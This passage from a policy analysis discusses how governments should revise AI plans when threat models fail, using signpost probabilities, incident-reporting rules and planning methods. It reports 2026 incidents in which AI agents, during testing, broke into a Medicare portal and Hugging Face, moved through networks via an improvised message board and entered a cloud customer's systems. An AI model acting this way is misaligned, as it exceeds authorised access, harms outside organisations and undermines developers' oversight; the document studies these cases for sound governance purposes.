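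They nevertheless warn against treating such indicators as automatic triggers for policy. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a milestone means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

Mengesha and colleagues are more favourable to automatic action. They describe "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to adopt a specified safeguard if a specified dangerous ability appears, and argue that states could use the same principle. Both positions have merit because some responses are much easier to reverse than others. A trigger can safely start a review or a phone call to an allied government without further debate, but ministers should decide on a licensing law once they know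 what set off the trigger.

Someone in government also has to watch the signposts between reviews. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public institutions keep a permanent function for monitoring AI capabilities, to detect when new kinds of harm or dependency become plausible. Sarma and colleagues add that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

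### How much one warning should change a plan

Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a threat model is wrong. They watch a signpost that gives a warning 80 per cent of the time if the threat model is wrong, and 10 per cent of the time if it is right. Out of 1,000 such threat models, 100 are wrong and 80 of these produce a warning. The other 900 are right, but 90 of them produce a false alarm. A warning is therefore genuine in 80 cases out of 170:

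P(wrong | warning) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 47%

If a second, independent signpost with the same error rates also gives a warning, 64 of the 80 genuine cases remain but only 9 of the 90 false alarms. The probability that the threat model is wrong rises to 64/73, or 88 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance that the threat model is wrong |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One signpost, no warning | 2% |
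| One warning | 47% |
| One warning, but no warning from a second signpost | 16% |
| Two independent warnings | 88% |
| Two reports of the same warning | 47% |

The last row matters because a single company statement can reach a minister through a newspaper, an embassy and an adviser, and seem like three separate warnings.

How sure officials need to be that the threat model is wrong depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a review costs £1 million and saves £5 million if the model is wrong. It is worth holding if the chance of that is above 20 per cent, so one warning is enough. Suppose an emergency law costs £50 million and prevents £60 million of damage, but only if the model is wrong. It is worth passing only if the chance is above 83 per cent, so officials would wait for a second warning, provided that the delay does little damage.

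False alarms become more common as officials add signposts. If a ministry checks ten independent signposts, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, there is a 65 per cent chance of at least one warning even when all ten assumptions are sound. Requiring two warnings before acting cuts the chance of acting on a false alarm to 26 per cent, but it also delays the response to a real failure. It is better to do a quick check after one warning and a full review after two.

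Nobody has measured these error rates for AI signposts, so officials should test how much the answer depends on them. If the false-alarm rate is 30 per cent instead of 10, one warning raises the probability to only 23 per cent. That would still narrowly justify the £1 million review.

### Setting triggers early enough

A correct warning does little good if the response takes too long. During an 18-month legislative process, METR's time horizon would grow about 6-fold at a 7-month doubling time (2<sup>18/7</sup>) and about 23-fold at a 4-month doubling time (2<sup>18/4</sup>). Officials therefore have to set the trigger for a response well below the level that worries them.

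Suppose a law must be in force by the time AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The last column allows five extra months for researchers to publish the measurement and a committee to meet.

| Doubling time | Trigger for an 18-month process | Trigger with five months of extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 hours | 17 hours |
| 4 months | 7 hours | 3 hours |

At the faster rate, a ministry using this signpost would have needed to start work on the law before February 2026, when METR's figure was 12 hours. At the slower rate, both triggers are above 16 hours, where METR's measurements were unreliable by May, so the ministry could not have relied on the signpost to tell when they had been reached.

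The example trigger, AI that can complete several-week software projects, is therefore a poor one for starting work on a law meant to deal with AI of that ability. If legislators began work when the horizon reached two working weeks, or 80 hours, then by the time the law took effect the horizon would have grown to nearly three working months at the slower rate and nearly eleven at the faster one. The trigger could still work well for activating a standby law that the legislature had already passed.

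Not every policy needs such an early trigger, since a labour ministry can adjust some measures as job losses appear. But Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to build, so the ministry must start preparing those before the losses appear.

### Who learned of the Medicare incident, and when

In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer reached outside systems during testing or training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the Australian case as one of a series of incidents involving OpenAI and other AI companies.

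The Australian incident came first, although the public learned of it later. In June, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicine. The model entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorisation and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

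Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reporting by the *Guardian*, adds some of the later dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
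| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence | 89 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 93 |
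| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | The government announces the incident | 98 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed the gap between its discovery in August and its email to "validating and investigating the facts". It later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI's security team had documented the incident. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of past runs, which it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Even if the law had required a report within three days of discovery, Australia might still have waited 58 days. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to check what agents have been doing.

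The government's own delay was shorter but easier to prevent. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The delay did little damage in this case, but it could have been disastrous if an agent had been copying itself from one network to another.

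### Which planning assumptions failed

The incidents contradict two common planning assumptions. One is that a cyberattack has a human attacker. OpenAI had given its agent a research task and said its models "took actions we did not intend". Officials who look for the attacker's motive, or hope to deter the attacker with a prison sentence, would have only the developer to focus on. The other is that harm starts when the public can use a model. The Medicare agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so a test shortly before release would have come too late.

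How much one incident should change a plan depends on how officials worded the assumption behind it. A single confirmed case of a model harming outsiders before release disproves the claim that this never happens, but only weakens the claim that most harm comes after release. Testing the second claim would require counting incidents and measuring their severity. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare incident relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A regulator could reasonably add checks during development while keeping its pre-release tests.

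Other assumptions held up, including the one that legacy systems like the portal were a danger. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, Australia's official advice to its agencies, already said that frontier AI increases the risks from known vulnerabilities, legacy systems and weak cyber hygiene. Security agencies gave similar advice in a warning reported by Cyber Daily. They were writing about attackers, but the advice to replace an old portal is equally sound if the intruder is an AI agent looking for statistics.

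Human attackers also remain a threat. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. If a government reacted to the Medicare incident by planning only for AI agents that misbehave, its threat model would be wrong again.

The two OpenAI incidents are not independent warnings, because the company found the Medicare incident through the investigation that followed the Hugging Face one. If the cause lies in how OpenAI supervises its agents, the Medicare incident adds little to the evidence from the first. An incident at another developer is better evidence of a problem across the industry. People also find more incidents when they search more, so a rise in recorded incidents after July may not mean that agents were misbehaving more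 often.

### When incident rules miss the warning

Governments are starting to rely on incident-reporting laws to warn them when a threat model is wrong. Gomez and colleagues tested whether such rules would detect the right cases. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention, drawing on existing AI laws and on rules from health, finance and other fields. They applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and varied the details to see when the result changed.

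Five of the ten incidents qualified for escalation, meaning that countries would need to coordinate a response. Two others produced an alert, and the remaining three were discarded. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had clearly played a part. The sample is small, and the people who wrote the criteria also judged the results, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of gaps such criteria have than of how often they fail.

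The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 leave a gap because they mostly require developers to report only after harm has occurred. California's thresholds include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and property damage above $1 billion. The Medicare incident fell far below both. Only one California trigger applies without confirmed harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which would not obviously include breaking into someone else's website.

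A different kind of rule comes from public health, where the International Health Regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same treatment for a few AI events, including help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's parameters and a developer's loss of control over a system. Such a rule makes sense when there is little time to intervene, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. People could still dispute how it applies. In Gomez and colleagues' test, a case in which an AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work received only an alert, although they had classed it as loss of control.

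Another gap concerns harms that are individually small. At its peak, the image generator in xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Assessing one image at a time would miss the scale. European financial firms must combine technical incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues borrowed this requirement for their criteria. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) goes further and tracks each type of incident through six phases, as epidemiologists do with a disease. A type of incident that was under control can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

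Some harms have no beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of long conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI reports that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that fires whenever such harm exists would never stop firing. Banks face a similar problem with fraud, and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger could be an unusual rise above a baseline, though there is still too little comparable data to establish one. Such a trigger would suit the chronic risks that Britain assesses outside its main register.

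Escalation criteria are designed to decide whether an incident requires a response, so even good criteria can discard an incident that shows a plan rests on a false assumption. One of the discarded cases was an allegation that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. It was excluded because AI was not in the chain of causes, but it would be one of the most important of the ten cases for anyone whose plan assumes that companies will pass on serious warnings. Governments should therefore send discarded incidents to the people who maintain the list of assumptions.

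### Relying on developers' reports

For most types of incident, only the developer can see the early signs, but Gomez and colleagues note that developers have the least incentive to report them. The victim may notice the damage without knowing that an AI agent caused it. Services Australia learned of the Medicare incident from OpenAI. Disclosure is still voluntary, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and the government has agreed to consider one.

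A company's published reports can also mislead a government. On 16 September 2026, six days after its email to Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, with six example cases. The Medicare incident did not appear to be among them. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting a third party are disclosed more slowly for security reasons. That is a reasonable precaution while a weakness remains unfixed, but a government that relied on the public reports for warning would have missed a break-in at one of its own agencies.

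Governments depend even more on companies for information about the automation of AI research. Sarma and colleagues consider this automation the most relevant early indicator of a sudden acceleration, and believe the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it. Each company may be reluctant to publish its figures if its rivals don't. Sarma and colleagues suggest joint voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments, because outsiders' estimates would be far less reliable.

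Developers' own triggers don't cover everything a government would want to know. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that these triggers are internal and separated by type of hazard. Developers have no explicit response to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or to a model that copies itself out of the company but then fails to improve itself.

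A government can depend less on AI developers by collecting evidence from other sources, such as its own server logs, reports from victims and tests by independent evaluators. One group of cases that Gomez and colleagues studied came from a Russian influence campaign that used AI to produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaign, and the researchers conclude that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed it. A government could also require officials to find out why a company has stopped publishing a figure that a plan depends on.

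### Disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

People can disagree about whether a precise numerical trigger has been met if nobody has defined what the number measures. "More than 50 per cent of AI research" could refer to tasks, working hours or important ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of its shorter research tasks, but the company's specialists still credited people with most of the main ideas. Advisers could therefore disagree over whether to tell a minister that the trigger was close or years away.

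Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds also differ substantially, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They compare the problem to climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds has delayed joint action. When a result is ambiguous, a company with a new product to sell has a reason to interpret it as safe, and a ministry that wants a larger budget has a reason to interpret it as dangerous.

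Officials can settle part of this in advance by recording the test, the required success rate and the people who will judge the result. They also need a rule for when opinion is divided. For example, a review might start if one-third of an independent panel believes a system has crossed the threshold. Officials don't need to wait for a majority, since missing a warning would do much more harm than holding an unnecessary review.

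Agreed definitions will also become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends mechanisms for changing both the value of a threshold and the metric itself. The scheduled review is a natural time to do this. Changing the metric just after a trigger is reached would look like an attempt to avoid acting on it.

### Exercises and red teams

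Officials can test an assumption before an incident occurs. They can hold an exercise, in which they act out or discuss an imagined crisis, or use red-teaming, in which a separate group looks for ways a plan could fail. Either method can reveal that the plan lacks a response to a threat, but not how likely the threat is.

Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop on AI with a think tank in March 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that its main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including the arrival of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also proposed limiting how much of certain kinds of work AI should do, and defining AI capability levels above which developers would need permission to continue.

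The workshop gave a useful warning that a plan built only around slow progress or human attackers would be too narrow. It was less helpful about the kind of incident that happened 15 months later, in which an ordinary agent breaks into a government website while looking for statistics. The report's summary lists six groups of security risks, but it attributes cyberattacks to malicious people and describes loss of control in terms of a rogue superintelligence. The incident fits neither description. The report also draws on background literature and does not necessarily represent the views of every participant, so its findings are not a verdict by the Canadian government.

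Finding weaknesses in routine procedures, such as how often an Australian agency checked its inbox, requires a drill. A workshop on the world of 2030 would probably not have revealed them. Officials could replay the Medicare incident with the details changed, as Gomez and colleagues did with their ten cases. In one version the agent might have copied patient records, and in another it might still be inside the network. Participants should receive only the information available on each day, because anyone who knows the ending will recognise the warning signs too easily.

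In a simpler drill, the organisers would send an unannounced message, identified in the body as a test, to each agency's public security address and record how long it took to reach someone with the authority to act. With a few hours' work, Services Australia could have discovered this way that its staff read such messages once a day.

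## How much of a plan must change when its threat model fails

When an assumption in a plan's threat model fails, officials need to change the measures that depend on it and can keep the others. This requires knowing which measures depend on which assumptions, and few plans record that.

### Finding the assumptions behind a plan

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning to fill this gap. Its client was the US Army, which had been planning up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argue that this was reasonable in the stable years of the Cold War but risky after the Soviet collapse, when no single future was very likely. Their method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

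1. List the plan's load-bearing assumptions.
2. Find the vulnerable ones, which plausible events could overturn within the period of the plan.
3. Choose signposts that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, explains the steps using the example of a dinner date. The plan assumes that the guest is free, which is fairly safe for a spouse's birthday but vulnerable for a first date. If the car is unreliable, repairing it is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend theirs is a hedge.

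The load-bearing assumption for the invented ministry with forty testers was that a model can't hurt outsiders before its release. Requiring developers to isolate their test systems from the internet would be a shaping action. Agreeing with cloud companies on how to cut off an agent that escapes anyway would be a hedge. To find hedges, Dewar and colleagues ask planners to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again from there. If the ministry had done this in 2025, it would already have had a draft of its revised plan when it needed one.

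The hardest assumptions to find are those nobody remembers making. Dewar warns that when a plan succeeds, its assumptions can become part of an organisation's routines, until nobody feels able to challenge them. He suggests showing outsiders the planners' list of assumptions and admitting that it may be incomplete, which encourages them to add any that seem obvious to them.

The evidence that the method works comes mostly from its developers. Dewar reports that in 1987 his team found that proposed military doctrine rested on a hidden assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. He says the doctrine changed as a result, but nobody knows what would have happened without that finding. Dewar and colleagues concede that following one plan over time can't prove a planning method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it.

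### Choosing the size of the response

In adaptive policymaking, officials prepare their responses to bad news when they design the policy. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) proposed this approach because they expected many of the uncertainties planners face to be resolved over time, so a policy should be able to change as information arrives. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, 2014) describes four kinds of response to a trigger. The examples here are invented.

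| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive action | The basic plan is sound but needs clarifying or protecting | The ministry states that giving a contractor access to a model counts as release |
| Corrective action | The goals still stand but part of the plan needs adjusting | Testers start work before the developer's own trials |
| Capitalising action | Events offer a chance to improve the plan | Ministers introduce a reporting law while developers say they would welcome one |
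| Reassessment | The goals have changed or critical assumptions have failed | The ministry chooses its threat scenarios again |

Reassessment is the largest response, but Walker stresses that it doesn't mean starting from nothing. Officials keep what they have learned about the measures and their effects, so the second round of planning should go faster.

The choice between correction and reassessment depends partly on how officials worded the plan's goal. If the goal was to stop dangerous customers, an agent that escapes without any customer's involvement shows that the goal was too narrow, and the ministry has to reassess the plan. If the goal was to limit serious harm from AI models, the same incident may require only corrections. A broad goal therefore makes a plan easier to correct, but it can be so broad that no event would force a reassessment. The ministry should therefore write down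 in advance which failed assumptions would require one.

### When a measure stops being enough

A measure that is right when a government adopts it can become inadequate later. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combine adaptive policymaking with a way of planning for this. They look for each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. They call the date when those conditions arrive the action's "sell-by date", and it varies between scenarios. Planners then draw a map, much like a metro map, of the actions that could replace each one at its tipping point.

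Their example is the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry periods. They defined success as no floods and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, for the next century. They estimated that the existing policy would be enough for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add another ten. Other actions would last longer:

| Action | Enough until | Relative cost |
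|---|---|---|
| Small rise in the lake's level (+0.1 m), using existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Larger rise in spring (+0.6 m), with changes to regional infrastructure | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Largest rise in spring (+1.1 m), with changes to regional infrastructure | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |

The Dutch government would not need a large rise in the water level before about 2080, so it could postpone the expense. It would still have to act early to keep the option open, for example by restricting building on land the higher water would reach. When old sluices need replacing, engineers could design the new ones for a different water level. More efficient use of water is a good first step because people who favour state control, environmental protection or free markets could all support it.

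The dates are rough. No fast model of the whole delta existed, so Haasnoot and colleagues simplified the case and relied partly on expert judgement. Later modelling suggested that the existing policy might last about 50 years at the same once-in-ten-years standard. A tipping point also requires a clear target, and Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes prefer vague ones.

Release testing reaches its tipping point when models can break out of a developer's test system. Officials who chose it when models could only answer questions may have been right at the time. They should ask whether a measure was mistaken from the start or became inadequate as models advanced. If it became inadequate, they need a replacement ready in time, and the failure is little evidence that the original decision was poor. The Dutch planners had decades to prepare their replacement, but an AI ministry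 may have months, so its equivalent of protecting land might be a drafted legal clause or a standing contract with outside testers.

### A misuse plan and an unauthorised agent

Suppose all six measures in the ministry's plan are meant to stop a person misusing a released model, but the actual threat is an agent acting without authorisation during a developer's tests, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes that incident mainly to a research model that was available only inside the company. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards at the time.

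The six measures depend to different degrees on the two assumptions that failed, a human culprit and a released model.

| Measure | Needs a human culprit? | Needs a released model? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Yes | Yes | Keep for misuse; irrelevant to the new threat |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Partly | No | Keep for misuse; irrelevant to the new threat |
| Pre-release evaluation | Partly | Yes | Retime and widen |
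| Incident reporting | Partly | Yes | Widen |
| Contacts with compute providers | Partly | No | Keep and widen |
| Expert staff | No | No | Keep, and retrain some |

**Customer checks** require a developer to verify who is asking for access to a model's most dangerous functions. They could not have stopped the July break-in, because no customer was involved. A criminal could still apply for access, so the checks should stay.

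DNA-synthesis screening also would not stop an AI agent from breaking into computers. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and verify the buyer's identity. The sequence check would work equally well if an AI agent placed the order, but the identity check might need changing, since the named buyer might not know about the order.

**Pre-release evaluation** needs the biggest change. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour behind the break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Testing therefore has to begin when a developer first lets a model use tools, and continue during training. The old tests measured whether a model would help a malicious user, and the new ones must also measure whether it stays within its authorised limits when nobody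 is trying to misuse it.

Testers also need to examine the model as researchers run it. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the finished product could have passed a test while the research version was dangerous.

Earlier testing adds a new assumption to the plan, that the test environment can contain the model. Dewar warns that a new strategy often introduces load-bearing assumptions of its own, and this one failed during an evaluation in July. If the ministry orders more tests without stricter isolation, it will create more opportunities for a model to escape.

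**Incident reporting** should cover unreleased models and near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A law covering only harm from released products would not have required a report. A better trigger for reporting would be any agent crossing a boundary its developer set, even if it does no damage.

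The ministry must also decide what a report should contain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which safeguards were active, whether the agent deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the ministry could ask for the basic facts first and the causes later. It should also set the period investigators examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left the June alert outside their assignment.

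**Contacts with compute providers** remain useful, but officials would have to ask them for different help. Under the old plan, officials would ask a cloud company to identify a criminal renting its computers. Axios reports that in the Hugging Face incident, the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. An official might now need the provider to stop an intruder inside an innocent customer's account, preserve the evidence and keep the customer's business running. The ministry should agree on a procedure with providers in advance.

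**Expert staff** can move between threats more easily than laws can, although their specialist knowledge may not transfer. Suppose ten of the forty testers switch to testing during development and need three months of training. At £120,000 a year each, their time in training would cost £300,000. Five new specialists in agent security would cost another £600,000 a year. Replacing the whole team would cost far more, and the ministry would lose the biologists it still needs.

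### Adding to a plan or replacing it

The ministry needs to add to its plan rather than replace it, because the incident disproves only the unstated assumption that misuse is the sole danger. An agent might break out of a test, and a person might also misuse a released model. To show that the ministry planned for the wrong threat, critics would need different evidence, such as repeated trials in which the best models gave would-be attackers no useful help.

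If the new work costs £900,000 in the first year and the testing budget stays at £4.8 million, the ministry has to cut nearly a fifth of its existing testing. That may be right if testing during development prevents more harm per pound. Officials would need to compare the two uses of the money to justify the cut, because the incident provides no evidence about how much good the misuse tests do.

Some measures need replacing. For example, testing a model's hacking skills is meant to prevent misuse, but it increases the danger from agents if testers switch off the model's safeguards on a network with a route to the internet. Adding another team without changing the test would not remove the cause of that danger.

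### A rule for revising one measure

A simple rule can help officials decide whether to revise a measure:

Revise if p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the measure rests on a wrong assumption, L is the loss that revising it would avoid in that case, and C is the loss caused by switching, which should include any protection against the old threat that the government gives up.

Suppose L is £10 million and C is £3 million. If p is 0.47, as it was after one warning in the earlier signpost calculation, revising avoids an expected loss of £4.7 million, which is more than it costs. If p is 0.2, the expected saving is £2 million, so officials should wait or buy a hedge. The break-even value of p is C/L, or 0.3.

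A hedge changes the calculation. Suppose officials could pay 0.5 for a standing contract with outside testers that would avoid 4 of the 10 if the assumption is wrong.

| Chance that the assumption is wrong | Net benefit of revising | Net benefit of hedging | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.0 | −0.1 | Leave the measure alone |
| 20% | −1.0 | 0.3 | Hedge |
| 35% | 0.5 | 0.9 | Hedge |
| 47% | 1.7 | 1.4 | Revise |

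When the hedge is available, revising is the best choice only if the chance is above about 42 per cent. An official who compares revising only with doing nothing would revise too soon.

Officials should apply the rule to each measure separately, because the costs differ. Updating the list of cloud-company contacts might cost 0.1 and avoid a loss of 2, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 5 per cent. A new law that costs 6 and avoids a loss of 10 is worthwhile only if the chance is above 60 per cent. After a single warning, the ministry should update the list but not yet pass the law.

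Officials also have to be clear about what p refers to. The July incident showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but it is still uncertain whether such incidents will be frequent or serious enough for the revised measure to avoid a loss of the assumed size. If officials set p at 100 per cent because one incident has occurred, their estimate of L must allow for years without any.

### The value of waiting

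The rule compares revising now with never revising, but officials can often wait for more evidence. Waiting is valuable if they can't recover the losses from a mistaken revision. Suppose they have had one warning and can wait six months for a second, independent signpost with the same error rates as the first. The chance that it also gives a warning is 43 per cent. If it does, the chance that the assumption is wrong would rise to 88 per cent, and officials would revise. If it doesn't, that chance would fall to 16 per cent, and they would leave the measure alone.

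The value of waiting depends on how much of the original loss of 10 they could still avoid after the delay.

| Loss still avoidable after six months | Net benefit of waiting | Net benefit of revising now |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

When a policy is irreversible, officials do better to wait if the delay forfeits little of the benefit, even though revising now passes the simple test. They should act if the delay forfeits more than about a fifth of the benefit, as it does with some AI harms that can't be undone. For example, once someone has copied a model's parameters and posted them online, no later policy can recall them.

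Making the policy easier to undo can make revising now better than waiting. In the first row, suppose officials who revised now could recover 2.5 of the 3 by reversing the change if the second signpost gave no warning. Revising now would then be worth about 2.3, slightly more than waiting. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends designing AI policies from the outset so that they can be revised and rolled back. The ministry could, for example, hire the new specialists on one-year contracts or put an expiry date on a reporting rule.

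Waiting helps only if officials expect to learn something that could change their decision. Doremus argues similarly in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that natural resource managers should adopt an adaptive approach only if they expect the learning to improve results enough to cover its extra cost. If developers don't have to report near misses, the ministry may learn almost nothing from six quiet months. It would do better to introduce the reporting rule first, because the reports will help it decide about the more expensive measures. Real options analysis is a fuller version of this calculation that puts a value on being able to delay or change a decision. Dutch water planners have used it to study how much flexibility to build into flood defences.

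### How much a wrong threat model damages

People who favour general preparedness expect most of a plan to survive a mistaken threat model, because someone has to take charge, call the companies and inform the public whatever happens. In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, coordination ranked near the top under most decision rules. *Designing for robustness* (Howlett, Capano and Ramesh, 2018) describes research that emphasises policies that let officials improvise when surprised. The ministry's staff and its contacts with cloud companies give officials this ability.

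The same pilot also shows where the argument is weak. Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments would be less able to improvise actions that directly involve private AI infrastructure, such as developers' models and computers. A government that has spent nearly everything on specialised measures will also have little general preparedness to rely on if its threat model fails.

The opposing view is that a wrong threat model also damages the institutions, data and law that a government would use to correct it, so patching the plan fails. If a ministry fears terrorists, it may give the lead to counter-terrorism officials, who could reasonably see a malfunctioning AI agent as someone else's responsibility. Its incident form may require a suspect, so staff reject reports without one, and the resulting statistics seem to confirm that people cause all the harm. The law may give the regulator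 power only over products on the market, and not over models still in development.

A government can also meet all its own targets while this happens. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns that trust in governance declines when policies meet internal compliance standards but fail in a real shock. In the invented plan, every developer could have passed all its release tests in the month an agent escaped.

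Evidence of such lasting damage comes from outside AI. The IISD–TERI–IDRC Adaptive Policies Project, which studied policies on farming and water, describes a rigid Canadian policy under which the rail system slowly deteriorated as conditions changed during the twentieth century. People expected more varied crops and better livelihoods after the policy ended, but neither appeared. The case shows that ending a bad policy may not undo its effects. However, the policy lasted much longer than any AI law has, so the case does not show how soon such damage sets in.

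Officials can find out which view fits their own plan by running a drill based on the new threat, using only existing staff and legal powers. If the team contains the agent after a few phone calls and one change to its procedures, general preparedness still works and patching is enough. If the drill stops because nobody has the authority to give an order, the law needs to be fixed first.

The data need a separate check, because a team can do well in a drill and never receive a real warning. The ministry could give outsiders a description of the June alert with the names removed and ask them to submit it through the normal reporting system. If the online form rejects the report because it lacks a suspect's name, a new team of agent specialists would have nothing to investigate until someone changed the form.

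## How AI policies have been revised so far

Governments have revised several of their AI policies. New evidence about AI prompted some of the changes. Others followed an election, pressure from companies or a missed deadline, even though nothing had disproved the policy's threat model.

### The British scenarios from 2023 to 2026

The Government Office for Science prepared its first AI scenarios for the safety summit of November 2023 and warned that parts of them might soon be out of date. It published them in April 2025, when much of the evidence was 18 months old, and replaced them in June 2026, 31 months after the summit. The office explains that AI capability, investment and adoption had grown quickly. It also cites two political changes: China's rise as the leader in open-weight models after DeepSeek's January 2025 release, and the American shift from safety to growth.

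Four of the five old scenarios have a close successor. The table compares each pair's scores on the five axes common to both sets. A single number means the score stayed the same.

| Old and new scenario | AI capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
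| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge → Take-Off | 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

Ten of the 20 scores changed. An annex to the 2026 report explains only six of these changes, and its explanation of the change to Slow Burn's access score does not match the narrative. The annex omits the lower scores for AI capability and security in Transformation Economy and the changed scores for access and adoption in Take-Off.

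The scores also don't show the most important revision, which is that the whole range of outcomes has moved up. The old scenario AI Disappoints and the new scenario Slow Burn both score 1 on AI capability. In AI Disappoints, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close supervision, whereas in Slow Burn they write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering. Progress by early 2026 had already made the old minimum for 2030 implausible, so here the evidence clearly drove the change.

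Open Frontier's score is misleading for the same reason. The score fell from 3 to 1, yet the scenario's AI systems can run cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks, while those in the "Wild West" were notable mainly for convincing fake video, text and voices. The team also moved supply constraints from the access axis to the AI capability axis, so a score of 3 does not mean quite the same thing in both sets.

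### What the merged scenario lost

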